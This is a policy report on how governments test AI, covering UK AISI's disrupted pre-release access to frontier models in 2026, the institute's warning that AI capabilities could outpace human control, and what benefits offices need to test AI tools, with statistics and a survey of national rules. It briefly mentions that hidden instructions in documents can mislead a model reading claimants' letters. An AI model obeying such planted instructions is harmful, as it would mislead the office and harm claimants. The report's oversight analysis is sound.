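On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. Because the model was not on general sale, the institute couldn't buy access to it. British officials feared that the US government would become the only one able to review frontier models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). In the same month, however, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

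The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared the models with partners, "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The White House didn't reply to either news organisation, and neither company would comment. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises the report and the responses to it.

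Anthropic already seemed to be complying. It had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations and that it was working with the government to extend access to others, including some abroad, as quickly as possible.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that developers could again give the institute early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account carried by the Straits Times, notes that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond. Nearly all public knowledge of the request and its withdrawal therefore comes from unnamed officials and newspaper reports.

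Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute regained access after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The wait for Mythos 5.1 was probably longer, since 40 days passed between its release and the reported policy change.

The American position was defensible, because a model that can find flaws in software can find them in American government systems, and any government would want to repair its own systems first. But Britain has the same interest. If its institute has to wait for another country's review, British hospitals and banks may have less time to prepare, or none if the developer releases the model as soon as that review ends.

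The institute had trouble with access well before this dispute. In 2024 Computer Weekly reported MPs' concern that some developers had not let it test models before release, although they had agreed to at the summit where Britain announced the institute. A law requiring developers to allow tests before selling a model in Britain would deal with that sort of problem, because they couldn't use inconvenient timing as a reason to refuse.

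It is less clear that a law would have helped in September. A developer required by British law to share a model, but asked by the American government to withhold it, might have kept the model out of Britain. The MPs acknowledge in *Guardrails for growth* that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. The EU's powers have the same weakness, although developers would lose more by leaving its much larger market. Compulsion might also make companies less open, because they may tell a research institute things that they would keep from a regulator. A legal right to test seems worth having as a minimum, but Britain would still need an understanding with the American government.

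### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which the government published the next day, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warn that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They say it is highly uncertain how far this will go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. Burnham read their conclusion to a committee of MPs, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The directors believe, again with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

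The warning is an expert judgement, not a test result. It deserves attention because the directors have seen many models before release and have no product to sell. But the companies hold the best evidence about AI speeding up research. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, reminded Burnham that Anthropic had removed much of the evidence from METR's report on this subject. The government can ask to see more but has no right to demand it.

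Burnham responded with four principles: humans should stay in control of AI, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. He suggested that some of these experts could work inside the companies. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries. The institute will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham asked companies to cooperate with UK AISI but did not announce a legal right to test their models.

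This quick response shows how much influence the institute has with ministers. Parliament has found the institute harder to reach. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, one of the two directors, that the institute had taken almost two months to respond properly to a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when MPs would be away.

### What reaches a council or a hospital

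Very little of this testing deals with a tool like the one in the benefits office, as the government intended. A test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent won't show whether it leaves important facts out of claimants' letters. When the government changed the institute's name in February 2025, a minister told Parliament that the institute's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The department would handle those subjects through other programmes, while the institute dealt with risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. In April 2026, Narayan (2026) said that the government wanted the vast majority of AI systems to be regulated at the point of use. For the benefits office, that means relying on the regulators responsible for its work and on its own checks.

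This focus makes sense for two reasons. England alone has more than 300 councils. If each had three AI tools and each tool took a specialist a month to examine, testing them all once would take 100 specialists nine months, and by then some suppliers would have changed their products. Many other organisations could also learn to test such tools, whereas very few can combine early access to frontier models with secret knowledge about weapons.

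Public bodies also benefit indirectly, because when a developer fixes a weakness that the institute has found, the fix reaches every office whose tools use that model. Tests of hacking ability matter to public bodies too, since they are targets for hackers. In November 2026 someone attacked the systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most British benefits. The Prime Minister's Office said that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools, though the investigation was still under way. Burnham told MPs that Britain's cybersecurity agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

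The same scarcity of expertise is also a reason to widen the institute's role. If few people in government know how to test AI, it is wasteful for them to help only with the most extreme risks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should also support British companies that test AI for others. It could build on its free testing software and help set the requirements that testing companies must meet to work on sensitive systems such as power networks. The national accreditation service could then certify companies that meet the requirements, giving public buyers a list of suppliers to choose from. The dispute with Washington strengthens their argument, because an institute that does little besides test unreleased models would have much less to do if developers stopped providing them.

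But they also warn against spreading the technical staff too thinly, and say the institute shouldn't lead the adoption of AI in the public sector. Even under their plan, the institute would not test a council's tools, though the council would find it easier to hire someone competent if it could pay.

More simply, the institute could publish more of what it already knows about particular models. If its testers found that hidden instructions in a document could easily mislead a certain model, that would matter a great deal to a benefits office using the model to read letters from thousands of strangers. But the details could help attackers, and developers might share less if they expected bad publicity. The institute could wait until the developer had fixed the worst problems, then publish a page that named the model and version and described the remaining weaknesses in general terms. The office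 would still have to test the tool on its own cases, but it would have a much better idea of what to ask the supplier.

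## What would an agency need in order to inspect a tool before adopting it?

To check an AI tool before using it, a public body needs the authority to refuse it, contract rights to test it and publish the results, technical access, local cases with known correct answers, skilled staff, time, and the right to test again after an update. Having most of these may not be enough. A benefits office with a skilled statistician will learn little if the supplier won't let her run old claims through the tool, and even a bad result won't stop the purchase if nobody has the authority to refuse the tool.

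Much of the evidence about how buyers manage comes from American cities. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They recruited the cities through professional contacts, and the sample overrepresented large cities, so small councils may well have more trouble than these findings suggest.

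### Authority to refuse the tool

One of the seven cities required every AI purchase to pass a review. An IT director there rejected a tool after its vendor told her that basic information about the model's performance was "proprietary". Reviewers in some other cities could not reject a tool, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendors had failed to meet the city's standards.

Sometimes a higher authority makes the decision for the agency. *AI in Public Sector Procurement* (Wamsley, 2025) quotes Emily Fiocco, chief auditor at Oregon's Department of Early Learning and Care, as saying the state told her to "accept all risk". The state might spot-check the tool after an incident such as a data release, but by then it would be too late to refuse it.

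Reviewers also can't refuse a tool they don't know about. For a large purchase, a city usually invites bids and has officials score them against set criteria. Below a certain price, employees can often buy what they like with a government purchasing card, and a free tool may not prompt any check at all. A free chatbot can give a claimant wrong advice as easily as an expensive one, but cities set these limits on the assumption that cheap purchases carry little risk, which is reasonable for goods like office chairs. One IT leader told Johnson and colleagues that it was hard to find out about cheap tools until someone had bought them. An employee in the same city had used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor. Gifts can raise bigger questions, as when Palantir, a data analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software.

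An agency can also acquire AI as part of software it buys for another reason. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal government's independent auditor, examined 13 AI purchases at four departments and agencies. One was the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole federal government. GAO reported that GSA bought software to track building maintenance and got a customer-service chatbot it had not asked for. One of the cities in the interviews stopped paying for Zoom because of worries about its AI notetaker. Refusing an unwanted feature is much harder when it comes with software that runs an office's payments, which the office needs more than a particular video-calling service.

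Very low prices make it easy to adopt a tool before anyone has checked it. GSA (2025) announced that federal agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each, and similar deals covered Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, giving about 3.4 million people access to AI tools, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). A GSA official said agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. That is a sensible reason for a trial, but Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, warned that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". By the end of a trial, staff may rely on a tool so much that managers would find it hard to take away.

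The deal that followed may make leaving a little easier. GSA (2026) announced a 27-month agreement with OpenAI, starting in October 2026, with half-price usage and no minimum spending. An agency can therefore stop paying at any time, although its staff would still have to change how they work. A trial keeps an agency able to refuse a tool only if the agency decides at the start what the tool has to achieve and who will end its use if it falls short.

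Some cities have closed most of these gaps. One sends gifts through the same central review as purchases, and another built its AI review into the online system it already used for buying. San José's privacy office approves low-risk requests quickly and reserves closer checks, including tests and a fact sheet the vendor must complete, for high-risk ones. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) recommends this model to the states and notes that San José runs it without a dedicated budget.

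### Contract rights to test and publish

A buyer has the most influence before it signs a contract, when it also knows the least about the tool. The seven cities had to sign before they could use any system that a vendor kept behind a paywall, and several employees regretted the terms when harms appeared later. One city had trouble reaching its vendor and then found that its contract allowed only five phone calls for support. A benefits office could avoid these problems by signing for a short trial first, or by making the full contract conditional on a test. The contract should let the office test the tool on its own cases, publish the results and leave without penalty if the tool misses agreed standards.

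Few contracts seem to do this. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, and 77% were boilerplate. Transparency, a category that includes audit rights, accounted for 5.3%, or about 200 provisions, slightly less than one per contract. Only 2.4%, or about 90, dealt with fairness and accountability, including bias testing, so more than half of the contracts had none.

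In 2013 Michigan signed a $47 million contract for a system called MiDAS, which wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people of fraud over the next two years. Kim and Kesari found that the contract had no meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent performance audits, and argue that such clauses could have exposed the errors much sooner. They might have, but only if the state had used them. The state could presumably also have checked a sample of the accusations by hand without the supplier's permission.

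Shared contracts can spread weak terms. In a wider collection of more than 600 state AI contracts, over four in five came through a single programme in which one state negotiates terms that others can adopt. This saves small agencies a lot of work, but if the first state doesn't negotiate a right to test, the others may not get one either. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy a tool that helps communities plan for disasters, because a new contract would have taken too long. Its officials told GAO that they could not then require the vendor to test improvements to the tool.

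Without a right to publish, an office that finds a fault may have to keep it from other offices about to buy the same product. In a similar case, FEMA couldn't share the outputs of a tool for assessing disaster damage with federal and state partners because it had not obtained the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract.

GSA has now written much stronger terms for federal buyers. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a clause that took effect in October 2026. It lets the government run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and suspend use of a model at any time. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including those users accept by clicking a button, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. But it covers only products in which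 a large language model is a material feature. An older tool that scores benefit claims from a fixed list of facts would fall outside it, so an agency would have to negotiate its own right to test.

### Technical access

A right to test is of little use if staff can only enter one claim at a time during a demonstration. The office needs a test copy that accepts claims in bulk, returns the summaries, scores and flags, and has no connection to live payments. San Antonio ran nearly 30 structured trials of AI products with their vendors. Tech Policy Press' *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, written by people who worked on the trials, describes poorly documented and insecure APIs, the connections that let one piece of software send data to another. These faults can delay a test before anyone has measured the tool's errors.

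With a working test copy, an office can learn a lot from black-box access alone.

| What the office wants to know | Is black-box access enough? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| How often the tool flags sound claims | Yes, with enough correctly labelled claims | Nothing more |
| Whether the tool makes more errors for one group | Yes, if the office knows who belongs to the group | Nothing more |
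| Whether changing one fact changes the flag | Yes, for the facts that the office tries | The scoring rules, to suggest other facts to try |
| Why the tool made an error | Only in part | The instructions, scoring rules and logs, and sometimes the weights |
| What the training data contained | No | The data, or reliable records of it |
| Whether the tested version is the one in use | No, though a test may reveal differences | Version records that the office can verify |

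The training data matters partly because it may include cases from the test. If the supplier trained the tool's scoring step on the office's old claims, the tool might do well on them because it had already learned the answers, and then do worse on new ones. The office can reduce this risk by testing on claims that arrived after training ended, but it has to rely on the supplier for that date.

To check whether the test copy matches the live system, the office could send the same 200 claims to both. Large differences would suggest that the versions differ, though a language model may also vary its answers by chance. Identical results would be some evidence that the versions match, but they could still differ on other claims.

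City employees told Johnson and colleagues that vendors often refused to share weights or training data, and three employees had been unable to get accuracy figures for different demographic groups. An office can replace those group figures more easily than the weights or training data, because it can calculate them from its own tests. Few benefits offices would know how to use the weights. Negotiating for the vendor's instructions, logs and version records would usually be more useful, because staff can compare them with the cases that went wrong.

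Some vendors were more helpful. One that sold autonomous drones was open about where they performed badly, and the city changed its rules to keep the drones out of those places. Such openness can save buyers a lot of testing, but they can't count on it.

### Local cases with known right answers

A tool that works well elsewhere can fail on local cases. In San Antonio's trials, systems that vendors had trained on closed campuses in distant midwestern cities often failed when staff used them in the field. Buyers also can't easily compare suppliers' figures, because vendors measure performance on their own private data and most public services have no standard tests. GAO advises using a test set that is representative and large enough to give statistically meaningful results.

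Old decisions may be wrong. If the office investigated only claims that looked suspicious, it may have missed problems in the others. A caseworker may also have misread the rules. Someone who knows the rules therefore has to label each claim again, preferably without seeing the original decision or the tool's flag.

The number of labelled claims depends on how small a difference the office wants to detect. Suppose a relative or carer fills in 5% of claims, and the office worries that the tool wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones in this group but only 5% of sound claims from everyone else. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large if one exists, which statisticians call 80% power. It will also accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap, the usual significance level. The number of sound claims it needs from each group is

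*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and 80%. The middle part of the formula reflects how much the two rates could vary by chance. The last part is the square of the gap, so halving the gap requires roughly four times as many claims.

With 430 claims in each group, the office would expect about 43 wrong flags in one and 21 or 22 in the other. If each of the 860 claims takes half an hour to label, one full-time person would need 430 hours, or about 12 weeks. The table gives the figures for other gaps at the same power and significance level.

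| False positive rates in the two groups | Sound claims needed per group | Staff hours to label both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 15% and 5% | About 140 | About 140 |
| 10% and 5% | About 430 | About 430 |
| 7% and 5% | About 2,200 | About 2,200 |
| 6% and 5% | About 8,100 | About 8,100 |

These figures hold only if the office can choose equal numbers of claims from the two groups. A simple random sample would need about 8,600 sound claims to include 430 from a group that makes up 5% of claimants, and labelling them would take one person more than two years. The office could use somewhat fewer, because the sample would contain so many claims from everyone else, but it would still have to label several thousand. Selecting from each group separately requires far less labelling, but the office can do this only if its records show which group each claimant belongs to.

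Even then, an office may have few cases to choose from. One that receives 9,800 sound claims a year would get only 490 from this group, so the test would use nearly all of them. A smaller office might have to combine several years of claims, during which the benefit rules might have changed. If the test finds no significant difference, the office still can't conclude that the tool treats the groups equally, because a test of this size would miss most gaps of one or two percentage points.

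Some failures, such as a summary that invents a debt, are so serious that the office wants none at all. If 300 tests produce no invented debts, the office can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%, because a tool that failed 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of passing all 300. At 10,000 claims a year, a 1% rate would mean 100 invented debts. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the office would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

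### Skilled staff

Collecting performance figures is easier than interpreting them. A privacy specialist in one city requested the R-squared value of vendors' models, a measure of how closely predictions match outcomes, but asked, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" Even with a good R-squared value, a benefits office would not know how many valid claims the tool would flag.

Larger organisations have the same problem. The US Department of Veterans Affairs wanted AI to help it decide benefit claims, but its officials told GAO that they struggled to set effective criteria for choosing a supplier because they had too few technical experts. Without such criteria, an agency may end up judging suppliers by their sales presentations.

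The test in the benefits example would need caseworkers to label claims, an analyst to choose the sample and calculate the error rates, and someone from IT to run the tool, but not a team of AI researchers. Someone who understands contracts should join them before the office signs anything, because the analyst may need rights that a standard agreement leaves out. An outside expert could supply a skill the office lacks. One of the cities, for example, worked with university researchers to evaluate a trial of a generative AI tool.

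City staff can do useful tests themselves. Staff in one city wanted to know whether their gunshot detector was still working well, but the vendor provided neither results nor advice on how to measure them, so they developed their own measures. Four of the 19 employees described evaluating tools in this way, while seven others thought the vendor should be responsible for evaluation. Vendors should test their own products, but they have little reason to publicise bad results and may not know which errors do the most harm locally.

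Managers also have to decide how large a gap between groups they will accept, since this limit can't be derived from a statistical formula. British councils have had little help with this. Local Government Lawyer's *Local authorities being left without adequate support to procure AI* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, reviewed 16 pieces of guidance and legislation relevant to buying AI and found them unclear about how to apply ideas such as fairness. Managers should set the limit before they see the results, because it is tempting to call a 5-point gap acceptable once the office has paid for the tool.

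### Time

An agency may have little time to test a tool, even though government purchasing is slow. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that federal contracts can take two years to award, partly because of market research and approvals. A supplier may replace its model more than once in that time, so an agency that tests too early may test a version nobody will use. It could wait until the contract is ready, but by then managers may be impatient to start.

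Twelve person-weeks of labelling seems modest beside a two-year purchasing process. Four people could finish in three weeks, and the office can do this work before it chooses a supplier. It can then run the same labelled claims through every product on its shortlist, which gives a fairer comparison than the vendors' own figures. But this works only if the vendors provide test copies before the office commits to one of them.

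More staff time won't speed up every answer, because an investigation or appeal may take months to show whether a flag was right. An office that can't wait could start with a small trial in which caseworkers make every decision without seeing the flags. Staff could later compare the flags with the outcomes, and a mistaken flag couldn't harm any claimant during the trial.

### Testing again after an update

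A test result applies only to the version tested, and cities had trouble controlling later changes. Six employees described struggling to switch off AI features in software that their cities depended on, including productivity features that vendors had added to office software. If a city can't switch off new features, it can't keep using the version it approved while it tests the new one.

The GSA clause requires suppliers to report, within seven calendar days, a "material change that materially increases" bias, or a change that weakens safeguards or makes a model less accurate. This is better than having no reporting duty, but it relies on the supplier to notice the problem and decide that it is material. An update could reduce errors overall while increasing them for claims that carers fill in, and a supplier that never measured errors for that group would have nothing to report. A benefits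 office would do better with a contract that requires the supplier to report every change to the model, instructions or scoring step, and to keep the old version running until staff have finished their checks.

Testing again should take much less work than the first test, because the office can reuse its labelled claims and concentrate on the claims where the two versions disagree. Suppose the new version flags 30 sound claims that the old one cleared, and clears 10 sound claims that the old one flagged. This is good evidence that the update has made wrong flags more common. A caseworker could reread all 40 claims in about 20 hours.

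The office should add new claims as claimants and benefit rules change. It also has to stop the supplier from training the next version on the test claims. This may be difficult, since three city employees said vendors had refused to let them opt out of training on their data.

Long contracts weaken the buyer's position further. The state contracts in Kim and Kesari's wider collection lasted seven years on average. Kim and Kesari propose shorter contracts and a rule of "no test, no renewal". The rule would give a supplier a strong reason to cooperate near the end of a contract. But a tool can change many times in seven years, so the office also needs the power to suspend it after a bad result.

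The supplier may have an advantage that no contract clause can remove. Tillipman (2026) examined a government contract with OpenAI that permitted a broad range of uses but left the company in control of the cloud system and its safeguards. This control might restrict the government more than the contract's wording suggests. A supplier of a benefits tool that rents its model also cannot keep an old version running once the developer withdraws it.

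### General-purpose assistants

Assistants such as ChatGPT, like the models behind them, have no single task on which to count errors. A caseworker might use one to summarise a medical letter, translate an email or explain a benefit rule, and 300 good summaries would show almost nothing about its translations. If the office ran 300 tests on each of 20 tasks, marking the answers at half an hour each would take 3,000 staff hours. Even those tests would not cover everything, because the answers may also depend on how the caseworker words a request.

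One participant told Johnson and colleagues that their team had bought a chatbot service without considering the basic risk that it might give people incorrect information. That risk was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor.

An office can make the problem manageable by deciding which tasks staff may use an assistant for, then testing it on those that could affect a claimant's money or rights. It might allow staff to tidy up an internal email after a quick check, require a proper test before they summarise medical evidence, and forbid them to ask the assistant whether a claimant is telling the truth. But a list of approved tasks won't control everything staff do. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved.

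The test should also measure more than speed. Eichler (2026), in *Policymakers urged to scrutinise AI productivity claims*, reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that most studies of AI productivity in the public sector focus narrowly on savings in time or cost. If a summary saves a caseworker ten minutes but leaves out the reason a claimant missed an appointment, the office may spend far longer on the appeal. A fair test would count the time spent checking and correcting summaries, and record which mistakes the caseworkers missed.

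All these results go out of date sooner because the supplier updates the assistant often. The office could keep a few dozen marked examples of each important task and rerun them whenever the supplier announces a change, and monthly to catch unannounced ones. A set this small would reveal only large changes, so someone would also need to check a random sample of staff's real requests and the assistant's answers. That requires access to the logs, which the office should ask for before it accepts the $1 licence.

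## What must public bodies check by law before they use an AI tool?

AI-specific rules in the European Union, Britain and Australia mostly require a public body to assess risks, complete a form or publish a statement. A benefits office there could adopt an AI tool and meet all of these rules without measuring how often the tool flags valid claims. American and Canadian federal rules also require some testing. The testing requirement matters because an official can fill in a risk assessment using little more than the supplier's brochure.

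| Whose rules | Who must test | With what access | Who sees the result | If the tool fails or nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, from December 2027 | The supplier; the public body assesses effects on rights | The supplier's instructions and accuracy figures | A regulator; the public usually sees a summary | The body must suspend a dangerous tool; fines on public bodies depend on national law |
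| US federal government | The agency | Code if available, otherwise outputs | An internal reviewer and the official who accepts the risk | The agency must stop using it, unless it has a waiver |
| Canadian federal government | The department | A right to test suppliers' software for audits and investigations | The public sees an impact assessment | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, decides |
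| UK | No AI-specific duty, though equality law can require checks | No guaranteed access | The public sees a transparency record | A court can rule the use unlawful |
| Australian federal government | The agency assesses risks | No guaranteed access | Mostly the agency itself | The government deals with it internally |

### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places most duties on the "provider", the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. A public body that uses the system is a "deployer". The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that authorities use to decide who receives benefits. Providers must test these systems and confirm that they comply with the Act before selling them. They usually do this themselves. Among the high-risk uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems, such as face matching, may need an outside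 assessor.

Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of overseeing the system, keep its logs, and suspend it if they find a serious risk. Before first using most high-risk systems, a public body must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. It must describe how and how often it will use the system, who might be affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff will oversee it, and what the body will do if something goes wrong. It sends the result to a regulator and puts a summary in an EU database, which is mostly public, though entries about policing and migration are not.

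The benefits office could do all this without testing the tool on any of its old claims. The provider has to supply accuracy figures, broken down for particular groups where appropriate, but the office doesn't have to check them on its own claimants. Other product safety law is broadly similar, and nobody expects a hospital to repeat every test on an X-ray machine. But a benefits tool's error rate depends heavily on who claims, so the provider's test can't replace a local one.

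The Act is also vague about what happens if a public body skips the assessment. Its main list of fines covers deployers' general duties but leaves out Article 27, and each country decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays with technical standards and national authorities. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

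Many public bodies will have even longer to comply. A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, but *Article 111, EU AI Act* sets a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Modulos, which sells software for complying with AI rules, reports that the postponement did not change this deadline. The exemption depends on when the provider sold the first copy of a product, so an office could buy a product in 2029 that was first sold in 2027 and hasn't changed since, and still have until August 2030.

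*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but people who want stricter checks could also argue that the delay only gains time.

The regulation did make one useful change for testing. To check whether its tool treats disabled people or ethnic minorities unfairly, an office may need data on disability or ethnicity, which European privacy law closely restricts. Article 4a now lets deployers use such data to look for bias, under strict safeguards and only if other data won't do, but states that they don't have to look. The regulation also weakened the duty to train staff. Public bodies must support their staff's understanding of AI but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

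Until the high-risk duties start, the office has to rely on older law. The EU's data protection rules already require an impact assessment before risky uses of personal data, and they give people a right to meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision. That right may not cover the tool's flags if a caseworker really makes the decision.

### American agencies have to test

The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as memorandum M-25-21, sets the clearest duty to test. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. Before using such a tool, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results expected in practice. It must also complete an impact assessment and have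 the assessment reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool. A named official then signs to accept the risk.

An agency without access to the code, model or data can test the tool through black-box access, or it can send test cases to the vendor, which runs them and returns the results. The second option is much weaker because the agency has to trust the vendor to run the tests fairly.

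If a tool doesn't meet the minimum requirements, the agency must stop using it. There are two main exceptions:

- **Pilots** are exempt if they are small and short and the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The agency must still follow the requirements where practicable.
- **Waivers** allow the chief AI officer to drop a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must review each waiver every year, report it to the budget office and normally publish a summary.

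An agency might also avoid the requirements by deciding that its tool isn't high-impact. A tool can still be high-impact when a human makes the decision, but an agency could argue that a summary of a claimant's letters is only background and not a principal basis for the decision. If the memorandum lists the use as presumed high-impact, an official has to make that argument in writing, and the agency must normally publish a summary. The agency doesn't have to publish its test results. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant couldn't sue simply because an agency had skipped the test.

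A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, requires contract terms that let agencies monitor a tool's performance and that bar vendors from training commercial products on non-public government data without consent. In December 2025 the budget office added a requirement that suppliers of large language models provide documents about those models. GSA's contract clause goes further than either because it includes a right to run automated tests.

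M-25-21 replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration but kept many of its requirements. In IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, described the new rules as a refinement of the existing ones. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. The first version of the government's 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, including 227 that could affect people's rights or safety. For most of those 227, agencies had obtained extra time to comply with the earlier rules.

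These rules cover only federal agencies and exclude national security systems, so a state-run benefits office would have to look to state law.

### Canada's questionnaire and its right of access

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including software that follows fixed rules. Before using such a system, a department must have a process for testing its data for unintended bias. It must also complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department will reduce it.

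The answers put the system in one of four levels, which determine its other duties. From Level II, the department must have outside or independent experts review the system and must publish the review or a summary. From Level III, a person must make the final decision. If a department scores at least 80% on the questions about reducing risk, it can take 15% off its risk score. A system with 52% of the possible risk points would be in Level III, which starts at 51%, but the reduction would lower its score to 44% and move it to Level II. The department's answers could therefore remove the requirement for a human decision, even if nobody had yet shown that the precautions worked.

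The directive is much stronger on access. If a department uses a supplier's proprietary software, it must obtain every released version and keep the right to test them for an audit, investigation or court case. It can also authorise outsiders to examine them, with safeguards against disclosure. American cities have had vendors refuse to share information and change products without asking, and these rules address both problems.

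Departments seem to have been slow to publish their assessments. In 2024 a team led by Joanna Redden of Western University listed 303 automated tools that Canadian public bodies had used or considered. By then the federal government had published fewer than 20 assessments, though some of the tools didn't need one because they made no decisions about people or belonged to other levels of government. In late 2025 the federal government published its own register of more than 400 AI systems. If a department breaks the directive, the Treasury Board decides how to respond, and there is no fixed penalty.

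### British records and a court's stricter view

Britain's main AI-specific duty is to publish information about the tools. Since 2024, central government departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Transparency Record for each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly. The duty also covers some agencies that provide services to the public. A record describes the tool, its supplier, its data, its risks and how staff use it. It has room for performance figures, but a department can complete it without running a new test. Departments can also withhold details for reasons such as security or commercial confidentiality.

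Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 records existed in January 2025, nearly a year after the government had made them mandatory. That figure counts records from all public bodies, including some that had published voluntarily. Councils and police forces are encouraged to publish records but don't have to.

Older laws, such as the Equality Act 2010, may require more. Under the Act, public bodies must consider how their actions affect different groups, including people of different races and sexes. In 2020 the Court of Appeal applied this duty to police use of live facial recognition in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*. The force had never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities, and the manufacturer had kept the training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges found this secrecy understandable, but held that it did not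 relieve the police of their duty. They ruled that the force had acted unlawfully, although they had no clear evidence that the software was biased.

For the benefits office, this judgment may matter more than the transparency record. It suggests a public body has to take reasonable steps to look for bias and can't simply rely on a supplier's assurance. But somebody has to go to court to enforce the duty, and a claimant who doesn't know about the tool is unlikely to do so.

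### Australia's public statements

Australia's policy on AI in government requires federal agencies to name an accountable official and publish a statement about their use of AI. Its second version also requires them to introduce risk assessments and an internal register of uses. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*, a page that uses a language model to follow changes in that department's statement, shows gradual progress. In January 2026 the department marked most of the requirements as "in development", with deadlines running to December. By July it had published a strategy and banned any AI use it had not approved. Its register was still unfinished in September.

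The department's statement names the tools that staff use, including several versions of Microsoft Copilot. In September it added a tool that produces machine-readable text from scanned and handwritten applications to the National Redress Scheme, which compensates people who were sexually abused as children in institutions. Staff must check the text against the original before making a decision.

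APS AI Tracker finds that the statement covers all eight things the government's standard requires, such as the purpose of using AI, how the department monitors it and whom to contact. None of the eight is a test result, so a reader can learn that staff check the converted applications but not how often they find a mistake. This is a reasonable minimum for a public statement, but an inspector would need the error rate.

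### The BOSCO ruling

When a public body or a court wants to inspect a tool, the tool's owner may say the contents are secret. The most important recent European ruling on this concerns BOSCO, a Spanish government program that decides whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO reports that the person qualifies, doesn't qualify, or can't be checked. It gives no reasons for a refusal.

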